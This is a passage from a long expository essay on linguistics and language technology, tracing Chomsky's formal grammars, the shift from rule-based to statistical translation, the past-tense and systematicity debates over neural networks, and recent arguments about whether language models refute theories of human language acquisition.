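- Noun phrase → "the man" or "the book"
- Verb → "took"

If we start from "Sentence" and apply the rules until only words are left, we get sentences such as "the man took the book". A grammar is "context-free" if each rule replaces one symbol, whatever surrounds it. Such a grammar can put one sentence inside another, because a rule for replacing "Sentence" can have "Sentence" on its right-hand side. To recognise nested sentences, a machine needs a stack, a memory from which it takes the most recently stored item first. Oettinger (1965) credits Chomsky and Robert Evey with proving independently that context-free grammars and machines with a stack describe exactly the same languages.

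Chomsky thought that even this was adequate for only a small set of simple English sentences, so he added transformations, rules that turn one whole structure into another, such as an active sentence into a passive one.

Computer scientists found the context-free grammars more useful. Programming languages also put expressions inside expressions, and a compiler has to work out that structure before it can translate a programmer's code into instructions for the machine. In 1959 John Backus of IBM invented a notation for the grammar of programming languages that is equivalent to Chomsky's context-free rules. Peter Naur used it in the official report on the language ALGOL 60, and *ALGOL, more than just ALGOL* argues that this report helped turn compiler writing into a science.

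Columbia University calls Backus's notation an application of Chomsky's generative grammar in its history of computing. But Backus said in an interview late in life that he had known nothing about Chomsky and thought he had got the idea from the logician Emil Post, whose work Chomsky had also used. The notation would therefore probably have appeared without Chomsky. Chomsky's influence is clearer in the theory of which grammars can describe which languages, and of what kind of machine each one needs. Computer science students still learn this theory, though Kornai notes that the field has largely forgotten its roots in linguistics.

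Chomsky's work on formal grammars contributed to computing, but computer scientists used only the mathematics. A compiler works whether or not children are born with a universal grammar, so its success isn't evidence that they are. Engineers even found the most use for grammars that Chomsky had judged too weak for human language.

### Translation and question answering by rule

Engineers began translating by rule without Chomsky's theory. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated selected Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules. But Chomsky offered a precise way to write much larger grammars, and by 1965, according to Oettinger, every working parser for human languages (a program that finds the grammatical structure of a sentence) used a context-free grammar.

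Transformations were harder to use. They lead from an underlying structure to the sentence people hear, so a parser has to run them backwards. Early programs first used a simpler grammar to generate possible visible structures, and often did much of the work before ruling out a wrong one. In *Transition Network Grammars for Natural Language Analysis* (1970), William Woods described a network that reorders and copies parts of a sentence while processing it, to reach the underlying structure more directly. He used this method in LUNAR, which answered geologists' questions about the Apollo moon rocks. At a demonstration in 1971, it handled 78% of the questions correctly. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which answered questions about a simulated world of toy blocks, was equally famous, but its grammar came from Michael Halliday, a linguist from a rival school.

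These programs worked in very small worlds. Ambiguity was one problem in ordinary text. At a *Panel on Semantics and Syntactics* (1962), researchers reported that a parser had found several plausible structures for one sentence from a technical text, and that nobody knew how to formalise the choice between them. "Time flies like an arrow" could be an order to time some flies, or a statement that flies of a kind called "time flies" are fond of an arrow. The grammar rules permit all these readings, but people hardly notice the odd ones because they know what is sensible.

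Exceptions were the other problem. Dictionaries list "quake" as a verb that takes no object, but Norvig found the sentence "It quaked her bowels". Someone writing rules can dismiss this as a mistake or allow "quake" to take an object, which would let in many sentences that English speakers reject. Each rule added to cover an exception can also add wrong readings of sentences the parser used to get right, so a grammar becomes harder to improve as it grows. Norvig spent about 14 years trying to make language programs work with logical rules before switching to probabilities. He saw colleagues make the same switch, but nobody go the other way.

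Some rule-based systems were still useful. The European Commission used one called Systran for decades. Starting in 1977, a program called Météo translated weather bulletins in Canada from English into French. The bulletins had a small vocabulary and few kinds of sentence, so the rules could cover nearly everything.

### The turn to statistical translation

IBM's speech recognition group, which included Jelinek, applied its method to translation in the late 1980s. Peter Brown and colleagues published the approach in 1990. To translate a French sentence *F*, the program looks for the English sentence *E* with the highest value of

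*P*(*F* | *E*) × *P*(*E*)

This is the group's speech formula with French text in place of sound. *P*(*E*) is higher for good English, and *P*(*F* | *E*) is higher for English that matches the French.

The program learned the second factor without a dictionary, from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. It began by treating every French word in a sentence as an equally likely translation of every English word in the matching sentence. But "maison" often appears where the English sentence has "house", while the other words vary. The program therefore raised the probability of that pairing, used the new probabilities to match the words again, and repeated this many times.

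In an early test on 73 sentences, IBM's researchers judged 48% of the translations acceptable. In US government tests a few years later, in 1992 and 1993, IBM's system produced more fluent English than Systran but conveyed less of the original's meaning. Statistical systems then improved as more translated text became available. Google replaced Systran with its own statistical system in 2007 and began replacing that with a neural network in 2016.

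### Is prediction enough for science?

Statistical methods dominated language engineering by 2011, when Pinker asked Chomsky at an MIT symposium about their success. Chomsky answered that there had been some successes and a lot of failures. He objected to defining success as "approximating unanalyzed data", which he considered new in the history of science. Norvig wrote his essay in reply.

Norvig uses the spelling rule "I before E except after C" to compare simple rules with statistical models. The rule is short and easy to understand, but in a trillion words of English, Norvig found that "cie" was nearly three times as common as "cei", because of words like "science" and "society". "I before E" is right 79% of the time, and adding "except after C" reduces this to 75%. A large table of letter sequences would predict spelling far better, though Norvig admits it would give no concise insight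 into how spelling works. To understand that, one would need to know about sounds, syllables and the languages words came from, and a model with that knowledge could still use probabilities.

Norvig regards engineering success as evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right scientifically. He also argues that scientists have always valued accurate description. To check, he looked through one issue each of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes, and judged that all of the work was more about accurate modelling than insight, though he admits that he may be biased. He estimates that businesses built on the ideas of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, earn trillions of dollars a year, while those built on Chomsky's earn under a billion. This comparison is even weaker evidence, because it measures how useful ideas are in products, and Chomsky was not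 trying to make products.

Generative linguists say much the same in their defence. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive*, as quoted by Hao, says that a theory's role is to "elucidate and explain", and that a for-profit company has different goals. *On the goals of linguistic theory* (2024) says the field aims to explain how people produce, understand and acquire language. The failure of rule-based translation does not refute a theory with that aim, but it does count against the engineers' separate hope that rules written by linguists would be the basis of language technology, which Futrell and Mahowald say was a common hope early on.

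Borchmann (2025) rejects this defence in *Language Models Model Language*. He follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who wanted linguists to prove their analyses by synthesis, as chemists confirm the composition of water by making it. Mańczak complained that after half a century nobody had written a generative grammar of a whole language. The requirement for synthesis is too strict, since astronomers explain stars without making one. His complaint also leaves out the English Resource Grammar, which linguists have been extending by hand since the 1990s and which can analyse most sentences in ordinary text. But that grammar comes from a rival branch of generative linguistics, and it needs statistics to choose among its analyses.

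The two sides also disagree about which data an explanation should be tested against. Norvig wants a theory to account for what people say and write, while Chomsky mainly wants it to account for which sentences speakers accept. Norvig suspects linguists of relying on their own intuitions, but these have held up fairly well. In 2013 Jon Sprouse and colleagues asked ordinary speakers to judge a random sample of sentence contrasts from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and the speakers agreed with the linguists about 95% of the time. Generative linguistics therefore makes predictions too, though about a narrower range of facts.

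### Annotated corpora and tests of grammar

Linguistics returned to language engineering through data. In the early 1990s, a team at the University of Pennsylvania marked the grammatical structure of about a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. Researchers could use this collection, the Penn Treebank, to estimate a probability for every phrase-structure rule. The probability of a whole analysis is then the product of the probabilities of its rules:

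*P*(analysis) = *P*(rule 1) × *P*(rule 2) × …

This finally gave parsers a way to choose among the many structures of an ambiguous sentence. The best parsers of the late 1990s, as Pereira describes them, also tied the probabilities to the main word, or head, of each phrase. Such a parser can learn that "with a fork" probably belongs to "ate" in "ate the pizza with a fork", and that "with anchovies" probably belongs to "pizza". These parsers combined Chomsky's kind of rule with the statistics he had dismissed.

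Language models don't need any of this, and linguists now contribute mainly by testing them. BLiMP, one of the English sets of minimal pairs that Hu and colleagues used, has about 67,000 pairs, which a program generated from linguists' templates. SyntaxGym has only about 1,000, but its designers wrote them by hand to avoid implausible sentences. CoLA contains single sentences, mostly from linguistics books and articles, with their authors' judgments. Similar sets exist for Chinese.

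A good test needs careful design, because a model might prefer "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" only because it prefers "are" in general. Futrell and Mahowald explain that researchers rule this out by also testing "The key to the cabinet", where the model should prefer "is". GPT-2 passes such tests in all but a few cases, while people produce the right verb about 85% of the time in sentences of this kind. But Futrell and Mahowald report that a simple model based on counts of short word sequences does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, so a high score there may not require much grammar. To write harder pairs, researchers have to know which small changes make speakers reject a sentence. Generative linguists have collected thousands of these contrasts, which are useful for testing models whether or not the grammar behind them is inborn.

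## What did Pinker and other critics say neural networks could not do?

The best-known argument over neural networks and language began in 1986, when Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* described a small network that had learned to produce past tenses. Two years later, *On Language and Connectionism*, by Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince, attacked their work at length. In the same year, Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued more broadly that networks could not explain human thought.

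Some of the critics' claims were about ability, for example that this kind of network could not get English past tenses right. Better networks have refuted many of these. Other claims were about explanation, and a network's success alone can't refute them, because it might produce perfect past tenses without explaining how or why people do it.

### How a network came to say "goed"

Children learning English often say "went", then "goed" for a while, and then "went" again. They can also form the past tense of a verb they have never heard. If an experimenter tells them that "rick" is an action, they will say that somebody "ricked". (Psychologists call this a wug test, after an invented word that Jean Berko used in 1958.) Adults don't say "goed" or "ricked", so most linguists concluded that children work out a rule, "add -ed".

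Rumelhart and McClelland thought that people's speech could follow a rule that isn't stored anywhere in their heads. They compared this to a honeycomb, whose regular shape can be described by a rule but comes from balls of wax pressing against each other.

Their network received the sound of a verb and had to produce the sound of its past tense. Its input was an unordered set of active units, so with one unit per sound, "pat" and "tap" would have activated the same units. They therefore split each word into overlapping groups of three sounds, using # for the edge of the word. "Came" becomes #-k-ay, k-ay-m and ay-m-#. But 35 sounds make nearly 43,000 such groups, and with a unit for each group, connecting every input unit to every output unit would have taken about two billion connections. So they used units for broader combinations. One unit, for example, came on for any vowel between two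 consonants that close off the mouth, such as k and m. This reduced the network to 460 input units and 460 output units.

About 212,000 connections linked every input unit to every output unit. The network had no hidden layer, so Rumelhart and McClelland could train the weights with Rosenblatt's old rule and did not need backpropagation.

They began with ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and showed the network each verb ten times. Then they added 410 more verbs, about four-fifths of them regular, and showed it all 420 another 190 times. After the first stage, the network's response was stronger for "gave" than for "gived". When they added the new verbs, forms like "gived" became stronger, and it took about 20 rounds for the correct forms to become stronger again. By the end, the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

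Rumelhart and McClelland explained the dip with a toy network that had to learn 18 patterns, 17 that followed a rule and one exception. They first taught it the exception and one regular pattern, which it could learn as two unrelated facts. When they then taught it all 18, nearly every example pushed the weights towards the rule, so the network began applying the rule to the exception. But the weights change only after a mistake. As mistakes on the regular patterns became rare, more of the changes came from the exception, and eventually the network got that right too.

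The verb network also reproduced some finer details of children's speech. Preschool children often leave verbs that end in t or d unchanged, as if they all worked like "hit", and the network often did the same. Children also add -ed especially often to verbs like "blow", and these were the hardest for the network. Rumelhart and McClelland thought these verbs were hard because they change in unusual ways and the network could learn little about them from similar verbs.

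Finally, they tested the network on 86 rarer verbs it had not seen in training. For the regular verbs, it got about 90% of the sound features right. But a word has dozens of features, and a few wrong ones can turn it into a different word, so the network could score 90% and still get many words wrong.

### Pinker and Prince's objections

Pinker and Prince called the model a "tour de force" because it made precise predictions that others could check, which was rare in research on child language. They checked those predictions and found many faults in the model.

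Critics objected to how Rumelhart and McClelland's network coded words, which was by the groups of three sounds they contain. Oykangand, an Australian language, has the words "algal" (straight) and "algalgal" (ramrod straight). Both contain the same groups, so the network can't tell them apart. "Slit" and "silt" have no group in common, so they look completely unrelated to the network, even though they contain the same sounds and neighbouring sounds often swap places as a language changes ("bird" was once "brid"). Rumelhart and McClelland had themselves cited this pair as evidence that their code kept different words apart.

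The staged training was a more serious problem. When Rumelhart and McClelland added the 410 verbs, the share of irregular verbs in the training data suddenly fell from 80% to 20%, which produced the dip. They defended the staging by saying that children learn the most common verbs first and that their vocabulary then grows very quickly. But Pinker and Prince cited evidence that the proportion of irregular verbs in what children hear stays about the same, and that children's own early vocabulary isn't unusually full of them. So the network reproduced the children's "goed" stage because the experimenters had trained it on an unrealistic mix of verbs. This is a very good objection to the explanation, even though the learning curve looked right.

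The network also produced odd past tenses, such as "membled" for "mail", and gave no answer at all for a few verbs. It turned "eat" into "ated", which combines the irregular form with the regular ending. Children make this error only if they mistake "ate" for the present tense. The network also turned regular verbs into irregular ones, such as "ping" into "pang", while children mostly make the opposite mistake. Pinker and Prince estimated that its strongest output was the correct form for only about 67% of verbs.

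The network also could not distinguish words that sound alike. It received only sounds, so it had to produce the same past tense for "ring" and "wring", although the correct forms are "rang" and "wrung". On the symbolic theory, a word is an entry in a mental dictionary, and its sound is only one of the things listed there. In Pinker's favourite related example, a baseball batter "flied out" and never "flew out". The verb comes from the noun "fly", meaning a high ball, and speakers seem to sense that it isn't the ordinary verb "fly".

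Pinker and Prince also complained that the network treated the past tense in isolation. The ending of "walked" sounds like t and that of "jogged" like d, just as "walks" ends in an s sound and "jogs" in a z sound, because the ending matches the sound before it. A linguist can state this rule once for the whole language, but a network trained only on past tenses would have to learn it again for every other ending. The network could also easily learn rules that no human language has, such as forming the past tense by saying the verb backwards, so that "brag" becomes "garb". A good theory of human language should explain why no language does this.

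They concluded that many of these faults came from connectionism itself, and that connectionists could fix the rest only by copying the symbolic theory. The first conclusion went too far, because they generalized from one network, which had no hidden layer. But their doubts about the approach were reasonable at the time, and Futrell and Mahowald, who are friendly to language models, call the critics' worries in those years well justified.

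### Words and rules

Pinker proposed instead that people memorise irregular forms such as "went" and make regular forms with a rule that adds -ed to any verb. Recalling an irregular form blocks the rule. A child who says "goed" has learned the rule but can't yet recall "went" reliably enough to block it. The rule also applies to verbs that resemble no other verb, which is why you can say that one politician "out-Gorbacheved" another.

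In this account, memory groups similar words rather than just listing them, so people sometimes extend an irregular pattern to an invented verb, turning "spling" into "splung", for example. Pinker therefore accepted that something like a connectionist network might handle the irregular verbs, and mainly denied that it could handle the regular ones.

Some patients with brain damage have more trouble with regular verbs and others with irregular ones, as we would expect if the mind uses separate mechanisms for them. Other researchers have questioned those findings. In a 2003 study, Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes asked people for the past tenses of invented verbs and found that even -ed was more popular with some verbs than with others, depending on which real verbs they resembled. Resemblance shouldn't matter if people add -ed by a single rule that applies to every verb. Albright and Hayes proposed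 that people have many rules, some broad and some narrow, and trust each one according to how often it has worked. Their theory is still symbolic, but it relies partly on statistics, as connectionist theories do.

### Modern networks take the same test

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, revisited Pinker and Prince's list of objections with a network designed for machine translation. It reads a verb and writes its past tense one sound at a time, so it can handle the order of sounds in a word, including "algalgal". They used 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and set aside a tenth for the final test.

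The network learned 99.8% of its training verbs. On new regular verbs it was right 98.9% of the time, though it had no built-in knowledge of how sounds work. On new irregular verbs it scored only 29%, but people would also have to guess at the past tense of an irregular verb they had never heard. All its wrong answers for these verbs added the regular ending, as in "throwed", and none were blends like "ated". It got "slung" right, presumably by analogy with "flung" and "clung". Its few mistakes on regular verbs were stranger, such as "thun" for "thinned".

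When Kirov and Cotterell trained one network on four verb forms together, it learned the past tense faster, which suggests that it could share sound patterns between endings. This answers another of the 1988 objections. Words that sound alike remained a problem, although Kirov and Cotterell point out that one could add a label to tell them apart. Needing such a label would lend some support to Pinker and Prince's claim that a word is more than its sound.

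They also kept the mixture of verbs constant throughout training, to avoid Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 mistake of changing it. Individual verbs then alternated between right and wrong forms, such as "clung" and "clinged", much as some researchers have seen in children. But there was no general stage of errors like "goed", which Rumelhart and McClelland's model had produced.

The last test used Albright and Hayes's invented verbs. Asked for the past tense of "rife", some people answer "rifed" and a few "rofe", and a good model of people should assign high probability to the same answers. Kirov and Cotterell measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model and the people rank the answers the same way and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Their network scored 0.48 on regular forms and 0.45 on irregular ones, while Albright and Hayes's rule-based program scored about 0.35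 on both.

Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, found that this result was partly luck. They trained the same design 20 times, from different random starting weights and on two versions of the verb list. All the networks learned the real verbs almost perfectly. On the invented verbs, their scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell's figures were near the top of these ranges.

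Corkery and colleagues tested whether each network is more like one person than like the average of a group by training 50 networks and pooling their answers. The match with people's answers rose to 0.45 for regular forms but fell to 0.19 for irregular ones. The networks overused irregular forms. For the invented verb "chind", people most often left it unchanged, while the networks most often gave "chound". The old rule-based program matched people best on six of eight measures. Stopping the training early brought the networks' answers on invented verbs closer to people's, but at that point they got only 6.5% of the real irregular verbs right.

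By 2019 a network could learn the English past tense, but researchers still had no good evidence that it learned the way people do. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) had already written that it wasn't clear who had won the debate, though they thought the 1986 model's core ideas about the role of statistics in how people learn and use words had spread through the study of language. Few of Pinker's allies had stressed that role.

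Tests of transformers have added to doubts about whether networks generalise as people do. Some Spanish verbs have a special stem in the "I" form and the subjunctive, as in "pongo" and "ponga" (from "poner", to put), but not in "pones". *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compares transformers with 107 Spanish speakers who saw two forms of an invented verb and had to supply a third. The transformers learned the pattern in real verbs, but none extended it to invented ones as people did.

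*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) also reports a wug test, this time of general-purpose language models, which had to supply the plurals of 30 invented words in several languages. The models' accuracy depended more on how many people speak a language than on how complicated its grammar is, probably because widely spoken languages have more text on the internet. If so, poor results in a language with few speakers may reflect a shortage of data more than any limit on what networks can learn.

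Some evidence also comes from inside such models. English speakers choose between "a" and "an" by the sound of the next word, but a model trained on text receives no sound. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) finds that the relevant information about sound nevertheless lies along a single direction in the lists of numbers that represent words. This looks more like a general distinction than a separate record for each word.

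### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection concerned systematicity rather than verbs or any other particular skill. Systematicity is the fact that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a theory of the mind to explain why.

According to the symbolic theory, the thought consists of a relation and three names in a certain order, something like *introduced*(Ann, Bill, Claire). To have the thought, a mind must have these parts and a way to combine them, so it can also form *introduced*(Bill, Claire, Ann). Inference rules also operate on these parts, so a rule that replaces a name with "someone" can produce "Someone introduced Bill to Claire" and will work on every other thought of this form.

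A connectionist, they argued, faces a dilemma:

1. Suppose the network has no separate parts for Ann, Bill, Claire and introducing. Then it could represent one of the thoughts without the others, and it is only an accident of training if it has them all. The network doesn't explain systematicity.
2. Suppose the network does have such parts, and processes thoughts according to how the parts are arranged. Then it is a symbol system built out of network units. The symbolic theory explains systematicity, and the network merely explains how the brain runs it.

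Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a neural network could behave systematically, so showing that one does is not enough to answer them. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with a language that has only four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A machine that stored them as a list would behave perfectly systematically, but nothing about the list explains why it should contain all four sentences and not just three of them.

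Paul Smolensky accepted that they had found a real problem and tried to solve it with mathematics. In his scheme, each word and each role in a sentence has its own list of numbers. To put a word in a role, the network multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, an operation written ⊗, and then adds up the results:

"John loves Mary" = **John** ⊗ **lover** + **Mary** ⊗ **loved**

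If the two roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the result is a table with John's numbers in the first column and Mary's in the second. Swapping the columns gives "Mary loves John". A network with this design can represent both thoughts for the same reason a symbol system can, so Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that it is a symbol system, as in the second half of their dilemma.

That reply depends heavily on the word "merely". Although they criticized connectionism, Pinker and Prince described a middle position in which the mind processes symbols but the hardware determines which symbols and operations it has. These might differ a good deal from the ones a linguist would propose. In that case, research on networks would change the theory of thought itself, not just add detail about the hardware.

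The symbolic explanation also has a gap. Goodale and Mascarenhas admit that one could write a symbol system in which only Ann may introduce people, but they answer that this would take an extra restriction, so symbol systems are systematic by default. This explanation therefore assumes that human minds have no such restrictions. A connectionist might similarly say that a network trained on enough ordinary language becomes systematic by default, because treating every combination separately would be wasteful. For that to be an explanation, someone would have to show why training reliably makes networks systematic.

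Fodor and Pylyshyn also criticized how networks learn, calling it "basically a sort of statistical modeling" and contrasting it with forming hypotheses and checking them against evidence. Rothschild thinks the success of deep learning has badly weakened this complaint, but he leaves open how well current systems capture the systematic side of thought.

The second half of the dilemma isn't a problem for an engineer, because a network that learns to process symbols correctly is very useful whichever theory is credited with its success.

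### Lake and Baroni's experiment

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni announced in *Nature* that a neural network had met the challenge. They tested people and networks on small invented languages, in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations on them. If "dax" means a red disc and "blicket" means "three times", then "dax blicket" means three red discs. The main test had two other operations, "surround" (red surround blue gives red, blue, red) and "after" (red after blue gives blue, red).

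The learner sees some examples and then has to interpret a new phrase. One colour word appears in the examples only on its own, never with an operation, so the learner can't interpret the new phrase by remembering a similar one. The 25 people who took the test had no special training and gave exactly the right answer about 81% of the time.

The network was an ordinary transformer, but Lake and Baroni trained it for this purpose on a long series of such languages. Each language had four colour words and three operations, and their meanings changed every time, so memorising the words did not help. The network received the examples and the question as one string, and its weights did not change during the test. A version trained partly on human-like mistakes scored about 82%, almost the same as people. Lake and Baroni report that a version trained only on correct answers was perfectly systematic.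 GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, scored 58%, but that result is weak evidence about the much stronger models that have followed it.

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the "perfectly systematic" version on new phrases. They kept Lake and Baroni's examples and operations, generated 100 random questions, and tried each question with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 questions, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

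Some of the failures look much like understanding "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". The network could handle phrases of the form "blue surround blue after blue thrice", where blue was the new colour, which it had seen only on its own. With "red surround blue after blue thrice", it gave the intended answer less than half the time. Its accuracy on this phrase should not depend on the order of the examples or on which colour is new. But accuracy rose to about 64% when the researchers shuffled the examples, and in the original order it was 62% when the new colour was green and only 16% when it was yellow.

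The network also depended closely on its training data, in which every operation produced between two and eight discs. It could learn a word for "repeat five times" but not one for "repeat nine times", or even for "repeat once", which leaves the disc as it is. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without any operations that produced four discs, the networks could not reliably learn "repeat four times", even though their training included operations that produced three and five.

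These results refute the claim that this network is systematic. They show less about people, because Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the new phrases. People missed about a fifth of the original questions and might find some of the new ones confusing, though it is hard to believe they would do worse with yellow. The paper's conclusion that current networks with generic designs don't behave systematically is too broad, because the new experiments used one small design trained on one narrow task. A large language model is trained on far more varied material and would need its own test.

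Their other argument would still stand even if a network passed every such test. Lake and Baroni showed that suitable training can produce human-like answers, but not why it must, or why every human mind turns out this way. They suggested that children might pick up the skill from many small tasks that require it. That would be the right kind of explanation, and psychologists could look for evidence of it in children.

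### What Pinker says now

Pinker has since conceded that language models can do more than he would have guessed from their design. He told the economist Tyler Cowen this in *Steven Pinker on Coordination, Common Knowledge, and the Retreat of Liberal Enlightenment*, a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded in September 2025. He added that his intuitions may be useless for systems with hundreds of billions of parameters.

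Pinker still doubts that language models explain how people think. He said that cognitive scientists might have been wrong all along about rules and mental models, or that language models might do something human-like in a very different way. He tends to think the latter. One reason is the amount of training, which he also cited in the 2022 debate, though he later raised his estimate from the equivalent of 10,000 years of listening to 30,000. The other is that the models make things up and blend things together, which he takes as a hint that they work differently from the brain. The amount of training is the better reason, because people also misremember and confuse things. To learn much from the errors, researchers would have to compare them in detail, as Corkery and colleagues did with invented verbs.

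Cowen also asked whether Pinker was discouraged that linguistics had had so little impact on language models. Pinker said he was. He could imagine that linguistics had simply been on the wrong track, but thought it more likely that linguists had failed to make themselves useful or to join the conversation. He also argued that the models contain several insights of linguistics implicitly:

- They have many hidden layers, which suits the idea that the regularities of language are abstract patterns and not links between particular words.
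- Their attention mechanism looks for relations between words that are far apart.
- They process pieces of text that correspond "more or less" to morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words.
- They represent a word by the contexts in which it occurs, which gives an indirect picture of its meaning.

These similarities are real, but they mostly don't show that linguists contributed anything. Attention and the usual way of splitting up text both came from engineering, and the latter often breaks words where no linguist would. Pinker's last example is his best, because linguists such as Zellig Harris, Chomsky's teacher, proposed in the 1950s that a word's meaning shows in the words that appear around it. Chomsky's programme went in another direction. Pinker said on Conversations with Tyler that the theories in a journal like *Linguistic Inquiry* have no direct counterpart in the models.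 He suspects that building in such insights would let developers use far less electricity and far fewer chips, but he said the models are too complex for him to be sure.

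## Does the success of language models refute theories of human language?

Pinker's doubts about language models are mild compared with the dispute among linguists. In March 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi released a paper titled "Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language", and people have been responding to it since. Much of the dispute concerns an old argument that children hear too little language to learn a grammar unless they are born with part of it.

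### The argument from scarce input

English speakers turn "The boy is happy" into a question by moving "is" to the front. A child who heard only short sentences might conclude that the rule is to move the first "is". But that rule turns "The boy who is sleeping is happy" into "Is the boy who sleeping is happy?" The correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause, so it depends on the sentence's structure, not just its word order. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got 30 children aged three to five to ask such questions. The children made various mistakes, but never this one. Chomsky had long argued that children hear too few such questions to learn the correct rule from them.

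Hao sets out the general argument in a version by the linguists Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz, who doubted it. It goes roughly like this:

1. Children learn their first language either from data alone or with inborn help.
2. From data alone, they could never learn anything for which they lack crucial evidence.
3. They do learn such things.
4. Therefore they have inborn help.

Generative linguists say that what helps children learn language is universal grammar. That claim needs further argument, because the help could also come from something more general, such as a tendency to group things into hierarchies, which people use in planning as well as talking.

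Pullum and Scholz challenged the third premise in 2002 by finding some of the supposedly missing sentences in ordinary text. A language model could refute the second premise, that a learner without a built-in grammar can't learn the correct rule from what children hear. A single network that did so would be a counterexample, even if it didn't resemble a child's brain. Hao calls this argument the existence proof rebuttal.

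The rebuttal works only if the network has really learned the rule and its training text contains no more evidence than a child gets. The second condition is much harder to meet. In a commentary on Icelandic, Ármannsson and colleagues assume that children hear seven to ten million words a year, so a five-year-old has heard perhaps 35 to 50 million. GPT-3's training text was thousands of times as long.

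### Piantadosi and his critics

Piantadosi argued that models like GPT-3 had learned grammar without universal grammar, and could make up new nonsense in the style of "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". He also considered the models scientific theories of language, and better ones than generative linguists had produced. In a sentence that Hao quotes, he wrote that the models' success goes against "virtually all of the principles these theories have espoused", meaning the generative theories.

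Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull made nearly the opposite case in a newspaper essay published the same month. They wrote that chatbots learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". If that is true, the way chatbots learn can't explain why human languages are the way they are, which universal grammar is meant to explain.

The linguist Roni Katzir made a similar point in his reply to Piantadosi. He added that the models fail on some constructions people handle easily, and that they have only probabilities, while people also have a sense of what is grammatical. Kodner and colleagues replied that the central mystery is how children learn from so little, and that models trained on far more text do not solve it. They also pointed out that you need a theory of language to tell whether a model has learned one.

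Some of the other replies are weaker. Chesi (2025), in *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling*, complains that critics attack the trained model when they should look at the network's design. A trained model corresponds to an adult who already speaks the language. Universal grammar corresponds to the untrained network, whose design affects what it learns easily. Chesi, a generative linguist, also warns colleagues against arguing that neural networks explain nothing because they can approximate anything. Unrestricted rewriting rules, the starting point for Chomsky's own grammars, can also compute anything a computer can.

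### How much grammar do the models learn?

Researchers have mostly tested subject-verb agreement, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". In 2016 Tal Linzen and colleagues trained a recurrent network on sentences from Wikipedia to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong on less than 1% of sentences overall, but on about 18% of those with four misleading nouns between subject and verb. A network trained only to predict the next word did far worse.

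Two years later Kristina Gulordava and colleagues got much better results from next-word prediction. They also tested their networks on grammatical nonsense, made by replacing the words of real sentences with random words of the same type. On the Italian nonsense, the network chose the correct form about 86% of the time and Italian speakers about 88%. The network can't have done this just by learning which words usually occur together. According to Futrell and Mahowald, GPT-2 always preferred the correct verb after a plural subject, but only 79% of the time after a singular one.

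These networks all had the crucial evidence, because their training text contained plenty of sentences with a noun between subject and verb. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained networks without that evidence, on simple English-like text that included sentences like "I saw the key to the cabinets" but never ones like "The key to the cabinets is on the table". The verb always came right after its subject, so the text was equally consistent with agreement with the subject and agreement with the nearest noun. The networks preferred agreement with the subject, as people do. This is good evidence against the second premise, though only for one rule and a simplified English.

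Other parts of grammar are harder. You can say "The engineers ignored the claim that humans need syntax", but you can't ask "What did the engineers ignore the claim that humans need?" Linguists use the term "island" for a part of a sentence that a question word can't be moved out of, such as "the claim that humans need syntax". The same restriction rules out "It is syntax that the engineers ignored the claim that humans need", and it applies to several other constructions that look quite different. Generative linguists explain all these cases with one abstract structure, and regard islands as some of their best evidence for inborn knowledge.

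Language models learn that islands block some questions. But Howitt and Lidz report that the models' knowledge is less robust than people's and does not carry over properly from one construction to another. When Howitt and colleagues gave a model extra training on sentences of the "It is syntax that" type, the model learned the restriction for those sentences but lost it for sentences like "Syntax is easy to ignore", which should not happen to a learner with a single general rule.

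Most of this research is on English. Ármannsson and colleagues tested leading 2024 models on a common pattern of gender agreement in Icelandic. Native speakers accepted 99% of the correct sentences and 0.3% of the incorrect ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, and almost all the others did worse than chance. Children seem to master the pattern after hearing at most 20 million words, while the largest Icelandic text collection online has 2.6 billion. Newer models may well do better, but a model that succeeds only with more text than children hear still wouldn't explain how children learn the pattern.

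### Training on as much text as a child hears

The BabyLM competitions, which began in 2023, address the problem of quantity by limiting each language model's training data to 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the early teens, or to ten million in a stricter class. The organisers supply a mix of conversation (including speech to children), subtitles, books and encyclopedia articles. They test the models on BLiMP's pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and on other language tasks.

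The first competition drew more than 30 entries. The winners beat some models trained on trillions of words, so a good deal of English grammar can be learned from about 100 million words. The training was still unlike a child's, because the winning model went over the same text hundreds of times. The 2025 rules allowed only ten passes. Many entrants tried to imitate children by starting with easy sentences, but this mostly didn't help. In 2024 the organisers found that entries that used more computation tended to score higher, and that no entry that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models.

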